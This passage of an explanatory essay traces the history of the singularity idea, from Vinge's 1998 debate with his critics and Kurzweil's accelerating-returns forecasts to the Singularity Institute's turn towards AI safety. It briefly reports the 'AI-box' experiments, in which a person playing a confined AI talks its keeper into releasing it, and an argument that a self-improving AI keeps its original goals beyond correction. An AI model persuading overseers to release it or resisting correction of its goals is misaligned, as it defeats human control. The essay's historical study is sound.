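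This objection about output is convincing for a single gain. But Good and Vinge predicted a series of gains, with each generation of minds designing the next, and an economy that jumps by 50% every year is growing at 50% a year. The objection therefore depends on the earlier one. If each new design is much harder than the last, the jumps become rare or small. Otherwise, they could amount to very fast growth.

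Vinge did not answer the point about growth rates. When More raised the same issue, Vinge referred him to the analogy about simulation. Hanson tried to state the missing premise himself, that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved, and found two problems with it. First, progress had sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

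Hal Finney, another participant on the list, thought that Vinge probably did not have such a simple relationship in mind. He suggested that computers make little difference until their power passes some threshold. If they acquired problem-solving methods as good as ours, and their total power became thousands or millions of times greater than humanity's, problem-solving ability might plausibly grow by a similar factor. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and estimated that growth might reach one doubling every two years, but he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. A doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year, above the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth, so Hanson's conditional estimate already describes runaway change by that standard.

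Yudkowsky had published a more extreme calculation, which Hanson considered the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. It assumed that once computers do the hardware research, each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, speed reaches infinity after four. Hanson objected that doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of hardware researchers over the previous half-century, and that nobody would expect twice as many researchers to halve the doubling time next year. The same objection applies to Solomonoff's equations. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback and did not find it plausible as a scenario, partly because it left out improvements in the quality of thought.

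### More's two doubts

The philosopher Max More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, and he expected technological change to accelerate impressively. But he doubted two assumptions he found in Vinge's scenario: that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically, and that once superintelligence existed, everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

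More argued against a quick step to superintelligence. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence but have not used it to make themselves smarter. An AI might think faster than any individual, but a community of people can also gain speed by dividing up the work, and a fast machine would still have to wait for the results of its experiments. Enormous improvements in intelligence might therefore take years, decades or even centuries.

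John Clark, arguing with Hanson on the list, said that people can pass on what they learn but not changes to their brains, while an AI could pass on improvements of every kind to its successors. This difference also bears on the comparison with cognitive scientists. Hanson agreed that it would make progress faster if all else were equal, but asked how much faster, and whether all else was equal.

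Most people Vinge had talked to found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it, so he made the case for their doubts instead of defending the quick step. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why nobody had ever built a human-equivalent machine, and supplied a principle, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this principle, the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in ability.

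Vinge did not claim that the principle was true. Even if it were, it would delay human-level AI but would prevent it only if hardware stopped improving first, because a rising straight line eventually passes any fixed level.

Vinge suggested watching how people build large systems for a sign of which way things were going. If they kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If non-deterministic, more biological methods performed best, a singularity was likely, and within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. The developers of today's leading AI models train neural networks instead of coding their behaviour by hand, which looks more like the biological approach. This is weak evidence, since Vinge called his test unusually errant speculation.

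More's case against a sudden transformation was mainly economic. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity appeared to improve. The speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge referred him to the reasons already given for a very fast transition, but added that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. Elsewhere in his replies, he had warned about a hard takeoff during an arms race.

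Max More thus accepted that superintelligence could come but rejected Verticality, a combination that Vinge's own definition allows. But he refused to call the result a singularity, so he must have considered Verticality essential to the concept. He and Vinge could have agreed on every event in a slow transition and still disagreed about whether it was a singularity.

### Unpredictability and the reason to steer

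Vinge noticed that the commentators criticised his claim of unknowability more often than any other. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made this claim part of the definition of the singularity, because it tended to create a mental block. He also argued that the claim would remove any reason to try to make the singularity happen in a desirable way. It holds that we know little about the world after the singularity and that nobody can know more. But people have a reason to steer towards a good outcome only if they can tell that some present actions make it likelier than others do, and they cannot tell this if nobody can anticipate any consequences beyond the singularity.

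The argument shows that people who fully accept Unpredictability cannot work for a better outcome after the singularity without contradicting themselves. It does not prove that Unpredictability is false, because a discouraging claim can still be true.

They can do so if they accept only a milder claim. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, said that predicting an event means giving different probabilities to different futures. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Steering requires only such differences in probability. People could find them even if progress became "qualitatively less understandable", so Bostrom's argument does not affect the version of the claim in Vinge's summary.

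Several commentators gave examples of what people might be able to predict. Nielsen pointed to limits that would bind any AI, such as the apparent impossibility of faster-than-light signals and the proof that no known kind of computer can solve certain problems efficiently. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space as a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His "track hypothesis" was that the future should settle into one of a fairly small number of end states, each the best possible by some plausible set of values. He reasoned that the creators of a superintelligence would be able to influence its values, and that its technology would let it reshape the world to suit those values. Bostrom admitted that a serious mistake could give the machine values its creators did not intend. Even with the right values, it might be hard to compute what arrangement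 of matter would, for example, maximise pleasure.

Vinge had supported the strong claim by comparing our understanding of superhuman minds to a goldfish's understanding of us. Hanson replied that goldfish do not understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and he saw little reason why new concepts of mind could not be explained to them. Finney applied the comparison to insects, whose instincts contain a crude model of the world. In a butterfly's model, a person is a large animal to avoid, and the butterfly predicts people fairly well at that level of detail.

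Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He also thought that in a soft takeoff, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death, which makes sense only if such speculation can sometimes be right.

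In a mailing-list post, Damien Sullivan described a case that separates Unpredictability from Verticality. If people dissolved into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", science-fiction writers could no longer imagine stories about them, yet an economist might see only a modest rise in national output.

Part of the disagreement was about the word. In his 1997 mailing-list message, Bostrom had proposed calling the limit of prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for runaway change. Michael Lorrey argued in 1998 that people who became more intelligent would also see further ahead, so the singularity would always lie in the future. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would more properly regard it as a horizon. He preferred "singularity" partly because he expected a change as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also made a claim about personal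 identity that is not among Bostrom's three. He thought "horizon" implies that the same people survive the crossing, which he doubted if the change was large or fast enough. He compared it to the growth of an embryo into a child, whom we would hardly describe as an enhanced embryo.

### Vinge's ranking

In his post of 16 September, Vinge also ranked the scenarios from most to least likely, though he thought it "really foolish" to bet.

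1. A very hard takeoff based on fine-grained distributed systems.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, which he considered exactly as likely as the next scenario.
4. Metaman, Gregory Stock's idea of a global organism made up of people and their machines.

Vinge left the fifth place in his ranking blank. Metaman would probably involve a very gentle takeoff, and Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference believed it had happened centuries ago. Since he gave no probabilities, we cannot tell from the ranking whether he thought a singularity more likely than not. Three of the four scenarios end in one, so together they could easily be more likely than the second, which does not.

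Vinge's favourite scenario combined superhuman intelligence with very rapid change, although he had not made speed part of the definition. The failure he ranked second was that superhuman minds are never created. He did not list a scenario in which such minds appear but progress continues at its old pace.

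## What did Kurzweil predict, and where does superintelligence come in?

In *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". This is a version of the acceleration claim. Unlike Vinge, who called rapid change a side effect of creating superhuman minds, Kurzweil does not mention such minds in his definition. His forecast still depends on them, because he doesn't think people could sustain the pace of change on their own.

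### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out the theory behind the forecast in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). It has four steps.

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies tools for the next. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design better ones. This feedback makes growth exponential, so capability rises by the same percentage every year.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, and the percentage itself rises.
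3. Every particular technical approach, or paradigm, has limits. Its progress follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, becomes steep and then flattens.
4. When one paradigm flattens, engineers move to another, so overall growth continues.

Kurzweil treats biological evolution and technology as one process, but his best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century machines across five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He thought three-dimensional circuits would then take over.

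In the essay's model, V is computing power per dollar, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is total spending on computation. With constants a and b,

V = aW

dW/dt = bNV

Knowledge therefore grows at the rate abN. If spending is constant, so is the growth rate, and growth is exponential. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (His own solution has the square of time in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise only in a straight line. This is a slip in the algebra, and the assumptions do lead to his conclusion.)

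Sandberg questions why spending in this model grows independently of knowledge, when better technology would presumably make more money available. If knowledge raised spending, the model would reach infinity at a definite date, like Solomonoff's. Kurzweil resisted this in a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, arguing that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, so n users get a total value proportional to n log n. Such growth is double exponential but finite at every date. He also thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out any faster growth.

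Kurzweil applies the law to progress as a whole, whose rate he says doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then contain roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His figure matches a sum that counts each decade at the rate reached by its end, while a smooth rise gives about 15,000 years. A bigger difficulty is that, unlike calculations per second, a "year of progress" has no agreed measure across medicine, transport and agriculture.

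### Computing power from 2005 to 2045

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates, according to *Megvan a dátum* (2026), an article by the Hungarian news site Origo.

The 2001 essay contains a formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines. It gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a particular year:

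10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

To compare this with a brain, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The formula gives these values for the year the book was published and his two dates.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Equivalent in human brains | Doubling time |
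|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5 × 10^10 | 1/400,000 | 14 months |
| 2029 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 60 | 10 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 120 million | 8 months |

Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 50 trillion over the forty years. If the doubling time stayed at its 2005 value, the factor would be about 41 billion, so the rise in the growth rate makes the total increase about 1,200 times larger.

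The formula does not single out 2045. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, but where the bend appears depends on how far the graph extends. The date depends on how large an increase one considers transformative. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold", whereas Origo reports that the sequel predicts a millionfold increase. If both figures measure the same thing, they differ by ten doublings, or about seven years at the formula's rate for the 2040s, yet the predicted date is 2045 in both cases.

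### The sixteen years in between

Kurzweil expects computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thinks machines that pass it would quickly surpass people. They would combine human pattern recognition with a computer's speed and exact memory, and any skill one machine learned could be copied to the others. They could also read and change their own designs, improving themselves faster and faster.

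Machine superintelligence would thus arrive between the two dates, probably soon after 2029, though neither date is for superintelligence itself. By Vinge's definition, the singularity would begin then, but Kurzweil treats superintelligence as a stage on the way to the singularity.

The other development is inside the body, where Kurzweil expects billions of nanobots, robots the size of cells or smaller, to enter the brain's capillaries and interact with its neurons. Origo reports that in the sequel they connect the cortex to computers in the cloud without surgery. The biological part of a person's intelligence has a fixed capacity, but Kurzweil expects the machine part to double at least every year. If the machine part had 1% of the brain's capacity in 2030, it would overtake the brain by 2037 and have about 300 times its capacity by 2045. This calculation treats computing power as a measure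 of intelligence, but a person with 300 times the computing power might not think 300 times as well.

Sixteen years might seem long to readers of Good, because Good expected machines that design machines to set off an explosion, which would bend the curve of progress upwards. Kurzweil expects the same machines to keep progress on its existing curve. When some critics told him that acceleration must stop once change becomes too fast for people to follow, he replied that non-biological intelligence would allow it to continue. His forecast therefore assumes superintelligence, even though his definition of the singularity leaves it out.

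One of Kurzweil's illustrations fits Good's view better. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster, for whom a year would be like a millennium. If human researchers need a year to double computing power, researchers working a thousand times faster would need about nine hours, assuming thinking were the only bottleneck. Kurzweil's formula still has a doubling time of eight months in 2045. Slow experiments, factories and increasingly hard problems could explain the difference, but his model includes none of them.

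### Merger or takeover

Kurzweil calls the outcome a merger because he expects people to become superintelligent themselves. He writes that after the singularity there will be no distinction between human and machine, so there would be no separate group of machines to take over. He also argues that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will derive from biological designs and continue human civilisation. People who refuse enhancement would experience the machines as devoted servants, and caring for these people would take only a trivial part of the machines' intelligence.

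The argument from descent is weak. A machine with a brain-like design could still have aims that most people would hate, and calling it human would not change its behaviour. The argument from nanobots is better, but it depends on timing. If self-improving machines arrive in 2029 and nanobots work only in 2040, the machines will be ahead of everyone for eleven years before any merger. Kurzweil doesn't present the transition as safe. In the 2001 essay he wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control", and in the book he concedes that the singularity will make people better able to act on their destructive inclinations.

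The table compares his forecast with Vinge's.

| | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The creation of superhuman minds, which improving hardware makes possible | Exponential growth across technology, which superhuman machines keep going |
| Speed | Perhaps extremely fast, though speed is not part of the definition | Sixteen years from human-level AI to the singularity, with growth steep but always finite |
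| Predictability | Life afterwards is unknowable, a view he later held less firmly | Difficult but possible to say meaningful things about life afterwards |
| Date | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 |
| Who becomes superintelligent | Machines, networks with their users, people with close links to computers, or biologically improved people | People who merge with machines, and the machines themselves |

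One of these forecasts could come true without the other. If a laboratory built a superhuman machine in 2030 and daily life then changed slowly for decades, Vinge's singularity would have happened but Kurzweil's would not have.

### The choice of events

Kurzweil listed major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, to show that acceleration is much older than computers. It took two billion years to get from the first life to complex cells, but only fourteen years to get from the personal computer to the Web. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, using logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points fall close to a straight line.

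To answer the objection that he could have chosen events that fit, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scatter more widely but follow the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events into 28 milestones, which also follow the trend.

This reply addresses the quirks of individual list-makers, but not a bias they all share. Suppose someone in the year 2000 chose events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years earlier. The gaps between events halve each time, from 4,000 years to 500, which looks like steady acceleration. But the pattern may only show that people know recent history in more detail and consider more of it important. Someone with the same habit in 1900 would have found acceleration towards 1900. If all fifteen lists reflect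 this habit, or if their compilers borrowed from one another, their agreement adds little evidence that change really accelerated.

Modis also rejected the conclusion Kurzweil drew from the data. Sandberg reports that Modis estimated how much complexity each milestone added and found that an S-shaped curve fitted best, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of change doubles every decade. In a later response, Modis criticised Kurzweil's method, the independence of the data and the general assumption that technological growth accelerates. The computing data are much better evidence than the milestones, because the speed and price of a machine do not depend on anyone's judgement about which historical events matter.

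### Exponential curves that flatten

Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth within any one technological paradigm eventually ends, and he gives the example of rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run short of food and space. But he denies that technology as a whole must soon reach such a limit, because each stage creates better tools for the next and human ingenuity keeps supplying new options. By his count, computing had already moved to a new paradigm at least four times.

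The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, objected that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely. In the comments, a reader named Tyler Emerson defended Kurzweil's book by citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that one kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume could perform about 10^50 calculations per second. That is some 10^25 times the computing power that $1,000 would buy in 2045 by Kurzweil's formula. Emerson also thought that anyone who expected a hundred-year trend to slow would need extraordinary evidence. Another reader replied that if the trend has a limit, people are only guessing where it is.

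Lloyd's calculation shows that physics leaves plenty of room for computing power to grow, but not that engineers will find the next paradigm in time or that anyone will be able to afford it. Four past transitions are a small sample from which to predict another. The shape of the curve so far is also little help in predicting whether growth will level off. A quantity on the standard S-shaped curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is only about 10% below the exponential curve it began by following, and that difference would be invisible on a graph that covers many powers of ten.

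### Progress outside computing

Quiggin took the computing trend seriously but doubted that other fields shared it. He noted that the average American spent more time in a car than they had a generation earlier, and that biotechnology had recently produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. A reader pointed out that a publishing contract or a legal download would have prevented the delay, so slow progress in daily life isn't always a failure of technology.

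More recent figures also suggest a gap. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, the essayist Freddie deBoer writes that about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970, and slightly fewer than 6 today. He concludes that earlier generations achieved most of the progress. But the death rate fell by a little over 2% a year both before and after 1970. That steady progress is less gloomy than deBoer suggests, though it is far from a rate of progress that doubles every decade.

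According to Quiggin, advocates of the singularity reply that advanced technology will make the old limits irrelevant. For example, slow cars will hardly matter if people can transmit their minds at the speed of light. The advocates may be right, but their argument assumes that the disputed technologies will arrive.

Quiggin's most useful argument is about what happens when computing gets cheaper. In one scenario, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost. Computing then shrinks as a share of the economy and contributes less and less to growth, while the rest of the economy continues as usual. In the other, digital methods spread to more and more kinds of production, which then improve at the pace of computers. He gives the example of communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990.

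The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, their spending rises by half. If they buy only one and a half times as much, it falls by a quarter. As prices fall, computing's share of the economy therefore grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Growth continues at around 3% a year only if the elasticity stays very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. It might stay there if most problems resemble weather forecasting, where each improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computing power. In 2005 he judged the elasticity to be a bit above one. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he would not rule out a few years of growth at 70%, well above the threshold for explosive growth.

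Quiggin reposted the review in 2012 as *Singularity review repost* and again in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle that puts superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power". A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he applied the argument to the AI boom. He wrote that AI might take over the economy, or might transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unaffected. He found the second a little more plausible but thought nobody could be sure.

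### How the predictions have done

In 2010 Kurzweil scored his own predictions as 86% correct. An independent assessor might get a very different figure, because the result depends on how the assessor divides a forecast into separate claims and whether a prediction that came true late or only in part counts as correct.

In *Accelerating Intelligence*, for example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would disappear, glasses and contact lenses would project images directly onto the retina to create full virtual reality, and people would have very fast wireless connections everywhere. By 2009 mobile internet access was spreading quickly, but hardly anyone used such displays. One or none of the three predictions could count as correct, depending on how strictly they are judged.

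Kurzweil was also too optimistic about medicine. The biologist James Watson said that within fifty years, drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would be available in five to ten years. None had arrived by 2015, and the weight-loss drugs that became popular in the 2020s work largely by reducing appetite.

His hardware forecasts came closer. In the 2001 essay, he predicted that supercomputers would match his estimate for the brain by 2010, and the fastest machines did so by 2013. He also predicted that $1,000 would buy the same capacity around 2023. A leading graphics card of that time, Nvidia's RTX 4090, cost about $1,600 and performed about 660 trillion eight-bit calculations per second, or roughly 400 trillion for every $1,000. His prediction was therefore about 50 times too high, a delay of five to six years if capacity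 doubles every year.

The prediction of human-level AI by 2029 is still open, and whether it comes true will depend on how "human-level" is defined. The Turing test requires only conversation, but in the essay Kurzweil counted music, creativity, emotional understanding and moving physically through the world as part of human-level ability. No AI system had reached that level in all of these areas by late 2026.

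Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that human-level AI would not arrive even by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he thought faster hardware would not be enough. Developers would also need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and he thought the necessary understanding of the brain was unlikely by then. This is a serious objection to Kurzweil's main plan, because Kurzweil considered copying the brain's design the most compelling route. But today's leading systems were built by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without a detailed model of the brain. Kurzweil had suggested something similar in 2001, when he wrote of training neural networks and having computers read all the world's literature. If his prediction for 2029 comes true, it will probably be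 by this second route.

Origo writes that when Kurzweil first gave the date in 1999, scientists thought it would take at least another hundred years. Some forecasters now expect faster progress than he does. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027, according to jefftk's *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026). Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence on both sides. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of AI research and that each further gain takes more resources. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the company Anthropic and guessed, partly from data that outsiders cannot check, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress there.

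## Who brought the two ideas together, and why did some later drop the word singularity?

Kurzweil made the singularity famous, but the people who founded research on AI risk had met years earlier on the Extropians mailing list, where Vinge answered his critics in 1998. They took the term "singularity" into their first organisation. By the mid-2010s the most influential of them had stopped using the word, although they still expected superintelligence.

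### The Extropians

The Extropy Institute in California ran the list. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes Extropianism as a libertarian strain of transhumanism, the movement to transform human bodies and minds through technology. The Extropians hoped to eliminate disease, suffering and even death, perhaps through genetic modification, nanotechnology or uploading. They favoured artificial superintelligence because they thought it would help them achieve this.

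Bostrom joined the extropians mailing list in 1996, as a graduate student at the London School of Economics. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sandberg were also active there. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists Drexler, Finney, Minsky and Kurzweil among the notable members, but does not show how much each took part. Max More, who had doubted that the transition would be as quick as Vinge predicted, later recalled in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that this all happened before Silicon Valley "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement".

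The Extropians expected many technologies to advance together and transform human life. People who expect superintelligence to arrive at about the same time as many other advances have little reason to ask whether it is a separate forecast. According to *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007), the Extropians' FAQ once defined the singularity as the inflexion point of technological growth, without mentioning superhuman minds.

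### From building superhuman AI to making it safe

Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel quotes the essay's opening, which contains two different arguments.

The first is a version of the calculation Hanson criticised in 1998, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. Yudkowsky combined it with an estimate of the brain's processing power and arrived at 2021, though he added that he would personally "like to do it sooner".

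The second argument is Good's feedback loop, which doesn't depend on a hardware trend. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI or an enhanced human could start it. Yudkowsky then quoted Vinge on the point where extrapolation breaks down. He thus opened the essay with claims about acceleration, superintelligence and unpredictability, without distinguishing them. He later gave up the first argument but kept the second.

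He was also trying to bring about the singularity. On 1 January 2000 he published *The Plan to Singularity* and *The Singularitarian Principles*. "Singularitarian" originally meant a person who believes a singularity is coming, but came to mean one who works to bring it about. That July he and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

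The dates in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* suggest that the Institute shifted from wanting to build superhuman AI to wanting to make it safe, but more gradually than the usual short history describes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | The founders give the Institute's purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| September 2000 | Yudkowsky declares large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete |
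| April to June 2001 | He publishes *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to design a self-improving AI that keeps human-friendly goals |
| July 2001 | The Institute starts work on Flare, a programming language for building AI |
| March and July 2002 | In two "AI-box" experiments, Yudkowsky plays a confined AI and persuades another person to release it |
| 2003 | The Institute cancels Flare |

"Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that reliably benefits people, and building one was part of the Institute's purpose from the beginning. Goertzel, who knew Yudkowsky at the time, had the impression that he was more excited than frightened. Yudkowsky seemed to hope to solve the problem of friendliness himself, well before anyone else built an unfriendly machine. The founders seem to have thought safety much easier to achieve than Yudkowsky did later.

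According to the timeline, Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The publications suggest that safety had become a main subject by the spring of 2001, though the Institute kept developing a tool for building AI for another two years. On his personal website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", including *Creating Friendly AI* and his plans for reaching the singularity. The turn is best dated to 2001 if it means the change in the subject of his work, or to 2003 if it means the end of the views he later rejected.

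Yudkowsky also explains on his website why safety would have to come first. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he does not want people to die. Similarly, a mind that can rewrite itself will tend to keep the goals it started with. The goals of the first self-improving mind might therefore determine the whole future, and its makers might have no chance to correct a mistake. The prospect of an intelligence explosion, the original reason for excitement, is thus also the reason for urgency about safety.

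The Singularity Institute later simplified this history. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) said that it had argued "since our founding in 2000" that self-improving AI was an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. The word "Friendly" in the Institute's original purpose gives this some support. But the Institute can hardly have been making the full later argument at its founding, because its main thinker had not yet concluded that a superintelligence might lack human morality.

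### One definition for the Institute, another for its conference

The Institute defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", as quoted on the website Explaining the Future. Under this definition the two forecasts are almost the same, because creating a superintelligence would itself be the singularity, whatever happened next.

The two ideas are not quite the same because the definition requires less than superintelligence does. A mind slightly more intelligent than any person would meet the definition, but a superintelligence must greatly exceed people in virtually every field. An enhanced human brain, as in Vinge's fourth route, would also meet the definition.

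From 2006 to 2012 the Institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director from 2004, launched the series, and the investor Peter Thiel became an important donor. In the winter before the first Summit, Thiel matched other people's donations to the Institute up to $100,000. Emerson was probably the same Tyler Emerson who defended Kurzweil's book in the comments on Quiggin's review in 2005. If so, the head of an organisation devoted to Friendly AI was publicly defending the hundred-year trend in computing power.

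The fourth Summit was held in New York in October 2009. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) listed Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Sandberg, Goertzel and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey among the speakers. The organisers described the singularity as an "event horizon" beyond which present models of the future may stop giving reliable answers, after the creation of strong AI or enhanced human intelligence. This is the unpredictability claim, with superhuman minds as the cause. IEET's encyclopedia defined the singularity as a point when events would accelerate beyond a certain pace. The Singularity Institute's definition, the conference announcement and IEET's encyclopedia therefore each contained a different one of the three claims.

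The Summits also brought researchers together with people who had money. The best-known case is DeepMind, the London company that became one of the leading AI laboratories. Journalists have reported that two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, attended the 2010 Summit partly to meet Thiel, who became an early investor. Hassabis and Legg had already met at University College London. In January 2011 Hassabis also spoke at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence, and *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) includes a photograph of the talk. Hassabis and Legg were interested in building general AI, and this was one of the few communities that took the prospect seriously, so their attendance does not show that they shared its forecasts about the pace of history.

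### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky published his essay on the three schools in September 2007, about a year after the Summits began. The table gives each school's claims in full.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so we can predict when AI and other technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
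| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after that | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds more intelligent than ours can improve intelligence further, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and quickly produces superintelligence | I. J. Good and Yudkowsky himself |

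The core claims support one another because accelerating technology makes it more likely that someone will soon improve on human intelligence. Improved minds can then improve themselves, and a world with such minds in it would be very strange. But someone could accept the last two claims and reject the first, because a single breakthrough in AI might start the feedback loop while technology in general was stagnating.

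Yudkowsky complained that people mixed the three schools together into "Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by people who picked up the word from a blog post about a newspaper article and missed all three ideas. They concluded that some "crazy nerds" expected an unspecified huge event, and dismissed it as a religion. He called this fourth meaning of "singularity" Apocalyptism.

His division fits the ideas better than the people who held them. He wrote that Vinge had coined the word and that the Event Horizon was its original meaning. That matches Vinge's 1983 piece, but Ulam had already used "singularity" in 1958 for the result of accelerating technology. Vinge had also softened his claim about unpredictability by 1998, and he relied on Good for the second half of his forecast, so he belonged to the third school as much as to the second. Yudkowsky himself had argued from hardware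 trends in 1996, much like a member of the first school.

The essay didn't end the confusion. The science journalist John Horgan says his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. In a later interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him how his views differed from Kurzweil's.

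Yudkowsky rejected most of Kurzweil's case. He thought that AI was a software problem and that nobody could use Moore's law to predict when it would arrive. He also doubted that the first superhuman minds would come from people merging with machines. He pointed out that a century after the first cars, engineers could barely begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and a car would still be faster. He did not expect the algorithms to come from neuroscience either, just as the design of the first aeroplanes had not come from birds.

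Yudkowsky even doubted that change was speeding up. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, and he accepted that productivity was stagnating in developed countries. The only threshold he cared about was the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He thought nobody could know whether that point was near or far, because nobody has a graph of progress towards it. He firmly believed that an intelligence explosion was possible while doubting that change was currently accelerating, which shows that a person can hold the first belief without the second.

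Yudkowsky's most important disagreement with Kurzweil, for his own work, was about outcomes. Yudkowsky said that a good future would require hard work for which the key actors might have no immediate incentive, and that it was false to tell people wonderful times would come by default. Kurzweil also acknowledged dangers, but his forecast that humans would merge with machines gave people much less reason to make AI safety a separate field of research.

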